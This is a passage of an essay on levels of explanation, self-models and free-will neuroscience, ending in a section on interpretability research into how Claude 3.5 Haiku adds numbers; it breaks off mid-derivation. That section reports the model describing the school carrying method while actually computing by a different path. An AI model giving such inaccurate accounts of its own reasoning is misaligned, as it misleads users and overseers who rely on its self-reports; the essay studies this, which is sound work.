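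The boldest claim is that no one level contains all the causes. On the interventionist view this is true but not very surprising, since both pushing the neighbour and adding a domino change what happens. Ellis makes the stronger claim that physics gives a "causally incomplete" description of the world, because intentions and the rules of chess affect what particles do and are not physical variables. He finds it absurd that the particles of the early universe happened to be placed so precisely that the Mona Lisa was bound to follow, and adds that quantum uncertainty would have prevented this anyway.

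Neither argument shows that there are nonphysical causes. A starting state can determine a result that nobody planned, as the five cells of the R pentomino produce gliders. If quantum events happen by chance, the early universe did not determine that the Mona Lisa would be painted. But the physical events in Leonardo's brain and hand may still have been enough to produce each brushstroke.

Hofstadter does not go as far as Ellis. He writes that ideas push the microscopic parts of the brain around, but sees no room for forces beyond those of physics. He treats large-scale "forces" such as jealousy as ways of describing patterns in what the small parts do. Maden (2025) reads him the same way in *Do Neurons Push Thoughts Around?*. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a physicist's review of the book in Physics World, finds the domino example convincing but complains that Hofstadter abandons it when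 he concedes that physical law alone would determine how matter behaves. The review also objects that physical laws do not push anything, since they are only predictions and explanations.

The concession seems compatible with the example. Gravity and the springs are enough to keep the domino standing, and whether the number is prime still explains why the domino stands for 641 and 643 but not for 642.

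### What a self-model adds

The domino network represents a number but nothing about itself. Consider instead a program that has a self-model. It reads handwritten amounts on forms and stores an estimate of its own reliability, 98 per cent, based on a test in which it read 980 of 1,000 forms correctly. The program files its readings directly if the estimate is at least 95 per cent, and otherwise sends the forms to a clerk.

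Everyone in the test wrote in ink. Now 1,000 forms arrive in pencil. The program misses faint strokes, so it sometimes reads a 7 as a 1, and it gets only 700 of the forms right. It still files the 300 wrong readings along with the rest.

Someone who knew only the stored estimate could have predicted that the program would not ask for help, but would have expected about 20 errors. Someone who knew only how it handles pencil could have predicted 300 misreadings, but might have expected the clerk to catch them. If the clerk never makes a mistake, the number of wrong amounts on file depends on both facts:

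| | Stored estimate is 98% | Stored estimate is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Program reads 98% correctly | 20 | 0 |
| Program reads 70% correctly | 300 | 0 |

On the interventionist view, the stored estimate and the poor reading of pencil therefore both caused the 300 errors. Changing one number in memory would have prevented all of them.

It is less obvious that these causes belong to different levels. A programmer could trace the whole episode without asking what the stored number means: the program compared 0.98 with 0.95 and, because 0.98 was larger, put the readings into the file. But this trace would not show the programmer that anything was mistaken. The number is a mistake only as an estimate, so the programmer has to know what it represents and compare that with how well the program really reads these forms. An explanation that includes what the number represents also applies to other systems,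 since a program that stored the word "high" instead of a number would make the same kind of error, and so would an overconfident clerk.

Explaining what a system does when its self-model is mistaken requires describing both the model and the system itself, just as explaining why a hiker with a bad map walked into a bog requires describing both the map and the ground. Unlike the hiker's map, a self-model can also change what it represents.

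Suppose there is no clerk, and the program reads every form twice whenever its estimate of its own reliability is below 85 per cent. On pencil forms, it is right 70 per cent of the time with one reading and 90 per cent with two. If the stored estimate is 70 per cent, the program reads twice and gets 90 per cent right. If it then corrects the estimate to 90 per cent, it reads once and gets 70 per cent right. No estimate can be correct, because any estimate below 85 per cent leads to a reliability of 90 per cent, and any other estimate leads to 70 per cent.

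This is the same kind of jump that kept the pollster from correctly predicting Scriven's voters, but here one program is both the predictor and the system it predicts, and the problem arises without any desire to prove someone wrong. The program could avoid the problem by storing two figures, one for each way of reading. An engineer who knows the rule can also state the program's true reliability, whatever estimate it has stored.

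### Strange loops and further laws

Hofstadter thinks that in people, self-representation produces the self. He calls the structure a strange loop, "a paradoxical level-crossing feedback loop". Each step around the loop seems to lead to a higher level of abstraction, yet the steps end where they began. In M. C. Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands*, two hands draw each other, so each seems to be on a higher level than the other. That loop is an illusion, since Escher drew both hands. A television camera pointed at a screen showing its own output forms a real loop, but Hofstadter does not consider it a strange one, because the camera has no concepts and perceives nothing.

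His main example of a real strange loop comes from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel studied a formal system in which mathematicians can derive statements about whole numbers from axioms by fixed rules. He gave every formula a number, which turned statements about what the system can prove into statements about numbers. He then constructed a formula, G, which means that the formula with a certain number, G's own, has no proof in the system. If the system could prove G, then G would be false. So if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

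Mathematicians normally find out whether a formula has a proof by working up from the axioms, but Gödel could tell from the meaning of his formula G that every attempt to prove it would fail. Hofstadter describes this as downward causality. He compares it to explorers photographing a mountain from a satellite and concluding from the summit alone that no route leads up to it.

This is a remarkable way to find something out, but it doesn't seem to be a kind of causation. The axioms and rules already determine which formulas have proofs, just as the layout and the input determine which dominoes fall. The meaning of G provides a short explanation of why none of the infinitely many derivations ends in G.

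According to Hofstadter, the loop forms in a brain as a person acts, sees the results, and revises a lifelong picture of themselves. This requires both that people can form new concepts without limit, including a concept of themselves, and that they cannot perceive their own neurons. They notice their hopes and decisions instead, so the "I" seems to be what moves their bodies.

Hofstadter denies that Stanley, a robot car that drove itself across the Nevada desert, has an "I". Stanley tracked its own position, which is enough for a minimal self-model. But for an "I", Hofstadter would also require a rich memory of its past, expectations about its future, and thoughts about what might have happened instead.

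The Physics World reviewer objects that most conscious thought is not about oneself, and that Gödel's formulas refer to themselves without being conscious. These are good objections to the strange loop as a theory of consciousness, but they don't refute the narrower point that a self-model can guide a system well while leaving out how the system works. Anyone who relies on that self-model alone will be unable to explain some of the system's failures, as with the program, whose estimate of 98 per cent contains no information about faint pencil strokes.

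If mathematicians add G to the system as a new axiom, Gödel's method produces another formula that the enlarged system cannot prove, and the same happens each time they add the new formula. Scriven saw a parallel with the chooser in his theorem, who works out predictions in order to defy them. Each addition to a predictor's knowledge makes some new predictions possible, but a chooser who learns of the addition can make others impossible.

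Scriven therefore expected each explanation of such a choice to need a further law. Suppose a man knows that his friend always orders her favourite dish, the soup. She finds out that he knows this and orders the salad. He can explain her choice afterwards with a further law: she orders her second choice when she knows that someone expects her first. If she learns that he has worked this out, she may order the fish, and he will need another law. Scriven thought this series probably has no end, but that each law in it can be explained.

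This does not show that explanation needs more than one level. The man's laws are all about dishes and expectations, so they share a vocabulary. If the woman's brain obeys fixed physical laws, learning what he knows changes the state of her brain but leaves those laws the same. The red-and-green box is just as contrary, yet a single law covers everything it does. The series arises because people predict one another with generalizations that may stop holding once the person they describe learns about them.

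### Rosen's claim about organisms

In *Life Itself* (1991), the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen argued that organisms have no single largest model. If he was right, this would be a much more serious problem for explanation at one level.

A model in Rosen's sense is a set of measurements of a system. In *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), Chu and Ho give the example of a car. One model might record its speed and number of passengers, and another its mileage and fuel level. Together they distinguish more states of the car than either does alone. Rosen held that every system of a kind he called a mechanism, including any computer, has a unique largest model, which contains everything anyone could know about it. All its other models would be coarse-grained versions of that one. If organisms have no largest model, then no single description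 of an organism is complete.

Rosen's argument begins with the fact that organisms maintain themselves. A computer turns inputs into outputs, but someone else has to repair it. In a cell, the metabolism turns food into products, and a repair process uses some of these products to renew the metabolism. Something must also renew the repair process, and a second repair process would need a third. Rosen proposed that the metabolism renews the repair process, so that the cell produces everything in it except the food. He called this closure with respect to efficient causation, and he argued that no mechanism can have it, because a mechanism is the sum of its parts, and each part can be described by its own list of states.

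Chu and Ho concluded that Rosen's proof is wrong. They examined the simplest machine in his book. Rosen assumed both that a list of states describes a machine completely and that each function of a machine belongs to an identifiable part. Chu and Ho argued that these assumptions conflict, so his idea of a machine is flawed regardless of what he claimed about organisms.

They made the criticism more mathematical in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007). For any system with finitely many states, a largest model is easy to find, since it is simply the one that tells every state apart from every other. But even for a mechanism, they argued, one cannot work out from this model how the parts act on one another, so it does not contain everything knowable, as Rosen's proof assumes. They also argued that in finite systems, analysing a whole into measurements is never the exact reverse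 of building it up from parts, which the proof also assumes. (A year earlier, using a looser definition, they had found that the two do match in finite systems.)

A. H. Louie, a defender of Rosen, declared the 2006 criticism "null and void". Chu and Ho (2007) answered three of his objections in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*. Louie argued that no example can contradict a proven theorem. They replied that a correct counterexample would show that the supposed proof is faulty, and that they had used one of Rosen's own machines. Louie also objected to their definition of a mechanism, but their argument does not use the part he disputed. He also said that they had copied one of Rosen's diagrams incorrectly. They denied this and said that their argument did not depend on the diagram.

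These replies seem adequate, though Chu and Ho admit that their original argument was not a formal proof. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) called the status of Rosen's claim "uncertain and controversial". They expressed closure in the lambda calculus, a notation for computable functions, so it may be possible to simulate closed systems on a computer.

If Rosen's proof fails, organisms may still lack a largest model, but nobody has shown this. Even a sound proof would not apply to self-models in general, because Rosen's circle consists of a system producing its own parts, as a cell does when it renews its enzymes. A cell can do this without representing itself. The form-reading program does represent itself, but it renews none of its parts, so the proof would not cover it.

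### Whether a physical description is enough

The program and its pencil forms provide a simpler argument against a single level than Rosen's theorem does. An explanation of the errors the program filed has to include both what it represents about itself and how it really works. The self-representation matters because any equally overconfident system would have skipped the check, whether it ran on circuits, dominoes or neurons, and a description of the circuits alone does not show what these systems have in common. The actual workings matter because the program's estimate of its reliability is false and cannot explain why it misread a 7. In the version that sometimes reads twice, each account needs the other to be complete, because the program's reliability depends on its estimate of that reliability.

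A reductionist can accept all of this as a fact about what people need. The best reductionist answer is that a complete physical description, covering the circuits, the forms, the pencil marks and the history of the earlier test, would still fix every higher-level fact. Two worlds alike in every physical detail could not differ in whether 0.98 was a mistake. Someone with that description, unlimited time and a definition of "mistake" could work out that it was one. The same is true of the program's representation of itself, because it too is a physical state.

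The answer is convincing about what determines the facts. The dominoes, Gödel's formula and the program give no reason to doubt that the physical details determine the rest. Ellis may still be right that no experiment could establish that physics is all there is, a view he calls an unprovable philosophical assumption.

It is less convincing about explanation. Imagine someone with unlimited patience who calculates, from gravity and the springs alone, what the domino does for every input from 2 upwards. The domino stands for 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and falls for 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. This person could extend both lists forever without a mistake and still not know why 641 belongs in the first list and 642 in the second. To know that, they would have to notice that the numbers in the first list are the primes. They could notice this, but they would then be using the higher-level explanation as well.

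## Predicting choices from brain activity, and what counts as choosing

MacKay imagined an observer who reads a woman's brain and silently predicts her breakfast. Neuroscientists have since tried to predict much simpler acts from real brain recordings, and many people took the results as evidence that free will is an illusion. Judging that claim requires knowing how good the predictions are and whether an act that someone else can predict can still be a choice.

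### A signal that comes before the urge to move

Before people move voluntarily, a negative voltage called the readiness potential slowly builds up over the motor areas of the brain. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it a second or more before the movement. In *Time of conscious intention to act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) investigated whether people feel the urge to move when the build-up begins or only later.

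Six students took part, and five gave usable recordings. Each watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After the first lap, they flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first wanted to move. Other electrical activity in the brain obscures a single readiness potential, so Libet and colleagues aligned the recordings at the moment the muscle became active and averaged them in sets of 40.

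When the students reported no planning, the potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active and the urge came about 200 milliseconds before, so the potential preceded the urge by about 350 milliseconds. In series that included some planned movements, it preceded the urge by about 800 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to do it.

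The reported times are inexact. When the students felt a faint pulse on the hand at an unexpected moment, they placed it on average about 50 milliseconds before it happened. They also placed their own movements about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active. These errors are too small to explain a gap of 350 milliseconds, but they show that a person's report of when they decided is an estimate, which can be wrong like any other part of a self-model.

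A more serious limitation is that Libet and colleagues started from movements that had already happened and looked back at the brain activity before them, so they did not predict anything. This method cannot show how often the same build-up occurs without a movement.

### Seconds ahead, but little better than guessing

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) examined whether brain activity also reveals which of two acts a person will choose. People lay in a scanner that measured blood flow in the brain every two seconds. They pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, while a new letter appeared on a screen every half second. Afterwards they identified the letter that was showing when they decided. The researchers tested 36 people, scanned 14 who used both buttons about equally often without being told to, and analysed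 data from 12.

A program learned from nine scanning runs which patterns of brain activity went with left and right presses, then classified the presses in a tenth run. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the choice seven seconds before people said they had made it. Because blood flow lags behind nerve activity, Soon and colleagues estimated the true lead at up to ten seconds. Patterns in other regions, involved in preparing movements, carried information about when the press would come, up to five seconds ahead.

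*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts the program's accuracy at a modest 55 to 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50. That is too low for anyone to be confident about a single press, so it falls well short of a prediction in the full sense.

Predictions this accurate may not require a scanner. If a person switches buttons after 60 per cent of presses, anyone who saw the last press can predict the next with 60 per cent accuracy. Soon and colleagues checked for this and found that the number of times people pressed one button before switching looked random, and that the early information appeared about 12 seconds after the previous trial had ended. Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the design with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*. Even if the early signal is real, it may reflect only a leaning.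 Someone who is slightly thirsty is more likely to choose a drink than a biscuit, though they have not yet decided on either.

### Noise that crosses a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of the readiness potential is not preparation at all. In their model, a quantity x stands for activity in the motor system, and a movement begins when x reaches a threshold. In each short interval dt, x changes by

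dx = (I − kx) dt + noise.

Here I is a weak, constant input that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is the leak rate, so x drains faster the higher it is. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, a little below the threshold, and the person would never move. Noise makes x fluctuate, and eventually a run of upward fluctuations carries it over the threshold.

Averaging brain recordings backwards from a movement can produce a smooth build-up from random fluctuations. The same happens with share prices. Suppose someone finds every time a share price first reached £100 and averages the prices over the preceding days. The average will climb steadily towards £100 even if the price moved at random, because the price moves in small steps and every stretch ends at £100.

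Schurger and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 16 people doing Libet's task. They chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, then used the same settings to predict the shape of the readiness potential. The prediction very closely matched the recordings from the 14 people in whom they found a readiness potential (r² = 0.96).

They also tested the model with a second version of the task, in which a click sometimes sounded at a random moment and people had to press the button as fast as they could. If activity is always wandering, it will sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and those responses should be the fastest. As the model predicted, the voltage before the fastest responses was already more negative during the half second before the click, although nobody could have been preparing for a click they did not expect.

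In this model the brain decides when x crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. People in the experiment said they felt the urge to move at almost exactly that time, so Libet's gap disappears. Schurger and colleagues say they have shown only that the potential could reflect such fluctuations.

If they are right, noise explains only why a person moved at one moment and not half a second later. The person moved at all because they had agreed to. *The performance of mind*, a recent review, makes this point against Libet, arguing that the participants had consciously decided to move before the potential began and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late.

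Later evidence is mixed. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose when to skip a dull wait with people who skipped on instruction. Before the freely timed skips, the brain recordings became more similar across trials, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The noise model can reproduce this, but only with the added assumption that the noise shrinks before the skip. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports predicting lever pulls three to five seconds in advance, and argues that the activity is more structured than random fluctuations.

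Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, found that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, a result one would expect from the noise model. *Distinct motor preparatory signals correlate with coarse vs fine control*, a study of 25 people, instead links signals before a movement to how people control its timing. *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* finds no sign that the potential depends on breathing, based on new data from 17 people doing Libet's task.

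All these tasks involve choices that do not matter to anyone. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, experiments by Uri Maoz and others suggest that the readiness potential is missing before more deliberate choices. If so, Libet's result may not apply to the decisions people have in mind when they worry about free will.

### A contest against a predictor

In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues published an experiment in which a computer predicted button presses before people made them. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, the team's review, describes it as a duel. Each of ten people won a point for pressing a button on the floor while a light on a screen was green, and lost one for pressing it after the light had turned red. In the first stage the light turned red at random, and people won about two trials in three. The computer learned from brain recordings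 made in this stage which signals come before a press. In the next two stages it turned the light red whenever it detected those signals, and people won only about one trial in three.

In about 20 per cent of these later trials, people pressed the button on red. In about 15 per cent, they started to move but stopped in time. In the rest, they did not visibly move, either because they cancelled the movement early or because the computer raised a false alarm. Another brain rhythm that accompanies preparation was present in these last trials but not in trials where the red light came at random. This suggests that people cancelled a movement in at least some of them.

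In 40 per cent of trials the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the calf muscle became active. When the light did turn red that early, people hardly ever moved. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues concluded that people can cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun, until a point of no return about 200 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active. (A silent trial always continued until the person pressed, so some of its early predictions may have been false alarms too.)

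In an earlier paper, *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel* (2015), the same team, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, took people's failure to win as a sign that they have very little voluntary control over the signals. Both conclusions can be true, since someone who cannot prevent a signal may still be able to stop the movement.

These people resembled the red-and-green box, which makes any prediction it receives false. When the computer predicted a press, the light revealed the prediction, and if the light came early enough, the person did not press. The signals were good evidence of what a person would do if left alone, but they did not settle what the person would do after seeing the light.

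### Predictability is the wrong test

Even if brain scanners predicted every button press correctly, it would not follow that nobody chose which button to press. If a woman finds a wallet in the street, a friend who has known her for years can predict that she will return it, because he knows what she cares about. She returns it because she cares about those things, so his prediction gives no ground for saying that she did not choose.

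An act can be both predictable and chosen, and unpredictability is not enough to make something a choice. Nobody at a roulette table can predict where the ball will land, but the wheel does not choose a number. Antikythera's *Many Worlds*, a chapter of an online book on intelligence, gives a similar example of someone who tosses a coin over every profile on a dating app. This makes him unpredictable, even to himself, but he has left the choices to the coin.

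*Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (Practical Ethics, 2008) points out that Soon's result threatens "our" freedom only if "we" are our conscious selves. If a person is their whole mind, or their mind and body together, then activity in their frontopolar cortex is part of how they decide. This is a good reply to the claim that the brain decides instead of the person, but it doesn't explain what makes a brain, unlike a roulette wheel, capable of choosing.

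Scientists who study the will do not agree on how to define it. *Action fluency and conscious intention* describes one proposal that combines four features: the agent is aware of the action, the action is new or spontaneous, no outside event immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Returning the wallet lacks the third feature, since finding the wallet prompted it, and it may not be spontaneous either. Libet's finger movements have the first three features but hardly respond to reasons.

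### Dennett: the pattern that makes someone a chooser

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account of belief and desire on how people predict behaviour. They can predict a falling stone from physics (the physical stance) and an alarm clock from what it was designed to do (the design stance). They can predict a chess computer better by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, then working out what it ought to do (the intentional stance). For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and widely using the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. On this view, it chooses when the best way to predict what it does is to ask which option its beliefs and desires favour.

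The couple in the film *Before Sunrise* show how powerful the stance is. They part at a station in Vienna and agree to meet on the same platform six months later. As Antikythera explains, no physicist could predict from their molecules where either of them will be by then, because tiny disturbances grow too fast. But anyone who hears them make the promise has a fair idea. (In the sequel, only one of them turns up, because the other's grandmother has died. The stance gives good predictions, not certain ones.)

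Critics objected that this makes beliefs a convenient fiction. Dennett answered in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the facts that is shorter than listing them one by one. Listing 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 binary digits. If the dots form a regular design except for nine stray ones, one can state the design in a few words and give the position of each stray dot in ten binary digits, or 90 in all. The design is real despite the exceptions, whether or not anyone notices it. Dennett also imagined a huge pattern in the Game of Life that works as a chess computer. Finding its next move from the cells would require calculating an enormous number of updates, but a chess player who treated it as an opponent could often guess the move at once.

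The roulette wheel fails this test because supposing that it wants to land on 17 does not help anyone predict it. But the test is easy to pass. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has a few very simple beliefs, and someone who finds that absurd will want a condition about what happens inside the system. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up a stored reply for every possible conversation. It would be as predictable from the intentional stance as a person, but it seems to consider nothing. The table of replies would be far too large to build, so the example does not cast doubt on any real chooser, but it suggests that good predictions from outside are evidence of choice rather than what makes something a choice.

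### List: options at the level of the agent

Christian List sets a stricter standard in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019). He requires three things:

- **Intentional agency.** The system has goals and a picture of the world, and acts on them. Like Dennett, List thinks we should accept that people have these because the best explanations of their behaviour need them.
- **Alternative possibilities.** More than one course of action is open to the agent.
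- **Causal control.** The agent's intentions cause the action, in the sense that a different intention would have led to a different action. This is close to the interventionist answer to Kim's argument that physical causes leave nothing for the mind to do.

List argues that the second condition is compatible with determinism, despite appearances, because options belong to the level at which we describe agents. Suppose that a woman's beliefs and desires at breakfast are the same whether her brain is in state b₁ or b₂, and that the laws of physics determine that she will eat porridge if it is in b₁ and prunes if it is in b₂. Both futures are then possible given her psychological state, even though each brain state leads to only one.

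This is coarse-graining of a kind that Israeli and Goldenfeld had to avoid, because it discards the detail that decides the outcome. No rule stated in terms of beliefs and desires can predict which breakfast will follow.

One objection is that the woman was in b₁, and from b₁ she could only have had porridge. List replies that this mixes two levels. "Could she have chosen prunes?" is a question about an agent, and the theory used to answer it does not include b₁. The reply is coherent, but it makes the second condition easy to meet. A spinning roulette wheel, described without the exact position and speed of the ball, also has many possible futures. The wheel doesn't count as choosing because it has no goals or intentions, so it is mostly the first and third conditions that distinguish choosers from other systems.

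The honest friend is a harder case for List. If her character is part of her psychological state, that state may leave only one act open, which would make her seem less free than someone who was tempted to keep the money. List can reply that she has the option of keeping it but no reason to do so. Dennett did not need this defence. He cited Martin Luther, who reportedly said of his stand against the Church that he could do no other, but was not denying responsibility for it. Dennett seems right that this is a clear case of choice, so if choice requires alternative possibilities, they must include acts that the person would never choose.

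### Decisions as predictions that make themselves true

Ismael, who used the red-and-green box to argue against all-knowing predictors, describes a decision from the decision-maker's point of view. Some questions about oneself have no correct answer, such as Wolpert's "will your answer be no?" But if a computer is asked "What answer are you about to display?", any answer it displays will be correct, so accuracy gives it no basis for choosing among them. If the answer has further effects, the computer can choose the one whose effects best fit its goals.

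A person who asks "What will I decide?" is in the same position. Other people need evidence to answer the question, but whatever she decides will be the right answer. Ismael also distinguishes intentions from ordinary predictions in this way, using an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. "I'm going to be sick" is a prediction that may be wrong, while "I'm going to go for a walk" expresses an intention that helps bring about the walk. Decisions vary in how much they affect what happens. Deciding to raise a hand now almost guarantees that it will go up, deciding to get up early tomorrow is less reliable, and no decision affects whether the sun rises.

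To make a choice, a system must pick its answer because of the effects it will have. A self-fulfilling answer is not enough, since a machine that displayed a random number would also be right about what it was going to display. Ismael's example is a robot that has to avoid moving objects. To predict whether an object will hit it, the robot must account for its own movements. These depend on its choices, so it should choose the movements that make a collision least likely.

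*The Ammann Hypothesis*, the forum post with the two-state source that is hard to predict from outside, takes nearly the opposite view. A brain that predicts the world will also try to predict its body's actions. If it can't easily predict its own workings from what it observes of them, its actions will seem uncertain to it, as though a mysterious force were choosing them. The post suggests that people may call this uncertainty free will.

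This could be part of why people feel free, but it is a poor account of what choosing is. The honest woman can predict that she will return the wallet, and returning it is still her choice. A roulette wheel fitted with a computer that failed to predict the ball would have the same uncertainty about itself, and it would still not choose. Antikythera avoids the roulette wheel problem by adding conditions. In its account, a person imagines their future under several options, with some randomness in what comes to mind, and selects among these futures by how much each appeals to the imagined self.

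Ismael discusses a related argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd that people feel free because they generally cannot find out what they will decide any faster than by deciding, which treats a decision as computationally irreducible. Ismael objects that speed is irrelevant, because a person who could quickly calculate her decision could use the result to decide differently. That is true of someone who would react this way, but a person who calculated that she would return the wallet would probably just return it, so the ability to defy a forecast does not seem essential to choice either.

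### The objection from the past

Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody ever really chooses, however well they meet these conditions. Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Applied to the woman's breakfast, it runs:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before she was born, together with the laws of nature, entails that she has porridge.
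2. Nobody has ever had a choice about that earlier state.
3. Nobody has ever had a choice about the laws.
4. So nobody, including her, has ever had a choice about whether she has porridge.

The argument relies on the principle that if people have no choice about some facts, they have no choice about what follows from them. Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample in 1996. In their example, nobody tossed a coin, though someone could have. Nobody had a choice about the fact that it didn't land heads, because nobody could have made it land heads. The same goes for tails. But someone did have a choice about the fact that it landed neither way, since they could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and revised the argument so that people have no choice about a fact only if nothing they could have done might have made it otherwise. Tossing the coin might have produced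 heads, so the counterexample no longer works.

David Lewis questioned the premises instead. He agreed that if she had eaten prunes in a deterministic world, either the past or the laws would have had to be slightly different. But he distinguished the ability to break a law of nature, which nobody has, from the ability to do something that she would have done only if the laws had been slightly different. Lewis thought the second ability was harmless and was all she needed to be able to eat prunes.

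An incompatibilist will answer that an ability a person could use only if the laws of nature were different is no use to her in the actual world. The two sides seem to mean different things by "able", and a brain scan cannot show which meaning is right. For Lewis and other compatibilists, a woman who would have eaten prunes if she had wanted to was able to eat them. For van Inwagen, she was able to only if she could have eaten them with the past and the laws exactly as they were.

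List would say that the argument moves from a fact about physics to a conclusion about an agent's options, which belong to another level. Ismael reuses the point that radiation can always arrive from distant space, and concludes that no events in the woman's past fix her choice until she makes it. This is correct physics, but it adds little to her control over the choice, because she has no more control over distant radiation than over events before her birth. Ismael's better point is that the past, whatever it contains, leads to the act only through her decision. With a roulette wheel, by contrast, no wish or judgement lies on the path from the croupier's push to the number.

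Indeterminism alone would not give her control over when she presses the button. If the noise in Schurger's model were truly random, neither she nor her past would determine the timing. An incompatibilist who believes in free will therefore has to explain how a person can control an undetermined act, and nobody has yet given an explanation that most philosophers accept.

### Which accounts require a self-model

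As a reasonable minimum, which Dennett, List and Ismael could largely accept, a system chooses when its actions depend on how it represents its options and on what it is trying to achieve. One can test this by changing those representations or goals and seeing whether the action changes. If the woman came to believe that the wallet was her own, she would keep it, whereas no similar change would affect where the ball lands. The minimum does not require consciousness, though some people will think it should, and it does not refute van Inwagen, whose standard is higher.

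The accounts differ in how much the system has to represent about itself:

| Account | Is a self-model needed? | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | no | – |
| List's three conditions | no | – |
| Ismael's self-fulfilling decisions | yes | the system's possible decisions and their effects |
| *The Ammann Hypothesis* | yes | a forecast of its own actions, which must be uncertain |
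| Antikythera | yes | a self with preferences and a future |

A dog that goes to the fuller of two bowls can meet Dennett's and List's tests if it represents the food and wants it, even if it represents nothing about itself. A chess program meets Ismael's requirement in a small way, because it works through its possible moves and their consequences. It does not need to know about the circuits or code that produce its moves, just as the woman with the wallet does not need to know about her frontopolar cortex. The same tests apply to a language model, but its fluent talk about what it wants is not by itself evidence that it passes them.

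## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

A language model's statements about itself are easiest to check on a task that people understand completely, such as adding two numbers. A language model is a program that continues a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, calculates how likely every possible next token is, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation consists of many simple operations on stored numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights. Engineers wrote a training procedure that set them automatically, adjusting them repeatedly until the program predicted human writing well.

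The company that trains a model can therefore look up every weight and repeat every operation, just as anyone can compute every cell of Rule 30. The weights and the text so far entail how likely each next token is, so the calculation meets Hempel and Oppenheim's standard. But someone who read a record of billions of multiplications would still not know why the model answers "95" and not "94". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people know about how they do it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to narrow this gap by looking inside the model.

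### Two paths to 95

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 in columns. 6 + 9 is 15, so they write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, does the same sum. They found that it works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit in parallel:

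```
rough size    near 36, plus near 60          →  near 92
last digit    ends in 6, plus ends in 9      →  ends in 5
together      near 92 and ends in 5          →  95
```

The researchers' labels are only approximate, so the numbers in the first line don't sum exactly. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer. The estimate of size only has to be accurate to within five.

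The path for the last digit relies on something like a memorized table of one-digit sums. One component of the model responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same component is also active in text that hardly looks like arithmetic. For the journal *Polymer*, the volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, and when the model reads a citation to volume 36, the component helps it predict that the year will end in 5. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

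Just after the model answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues also asked it how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same components active as before, so the model had described the school method after using a different one.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, whereas its method of adding developed because training kept adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

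### Building an attribution graph

The evidence for the two paths comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal components contributed to one output and by how much. The obvious components to study would be the model's neurons, its basic computing units, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore work with a substitute, which they build and simplify in five steps:

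1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as "ends in 6". For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.
2. For the prompt they want to study, they add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another.
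3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature s to feature t is A = a × w, where a is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. Feature t becomes active if its contributions add up to more than a threshold.
4. They remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
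5. They look at the texts in which each remaining feature is active, give it a label, and group features that play similar roles.

A feature's label usually depends on judgement, but for addition the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.

The third step also shows why the model needs something like a memorized table. Suppose a single feature had to detect directly that two digits add up to 5. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Let p(x) be the contribution of x as the first digit and q(y) the contribution of y as the second. Then

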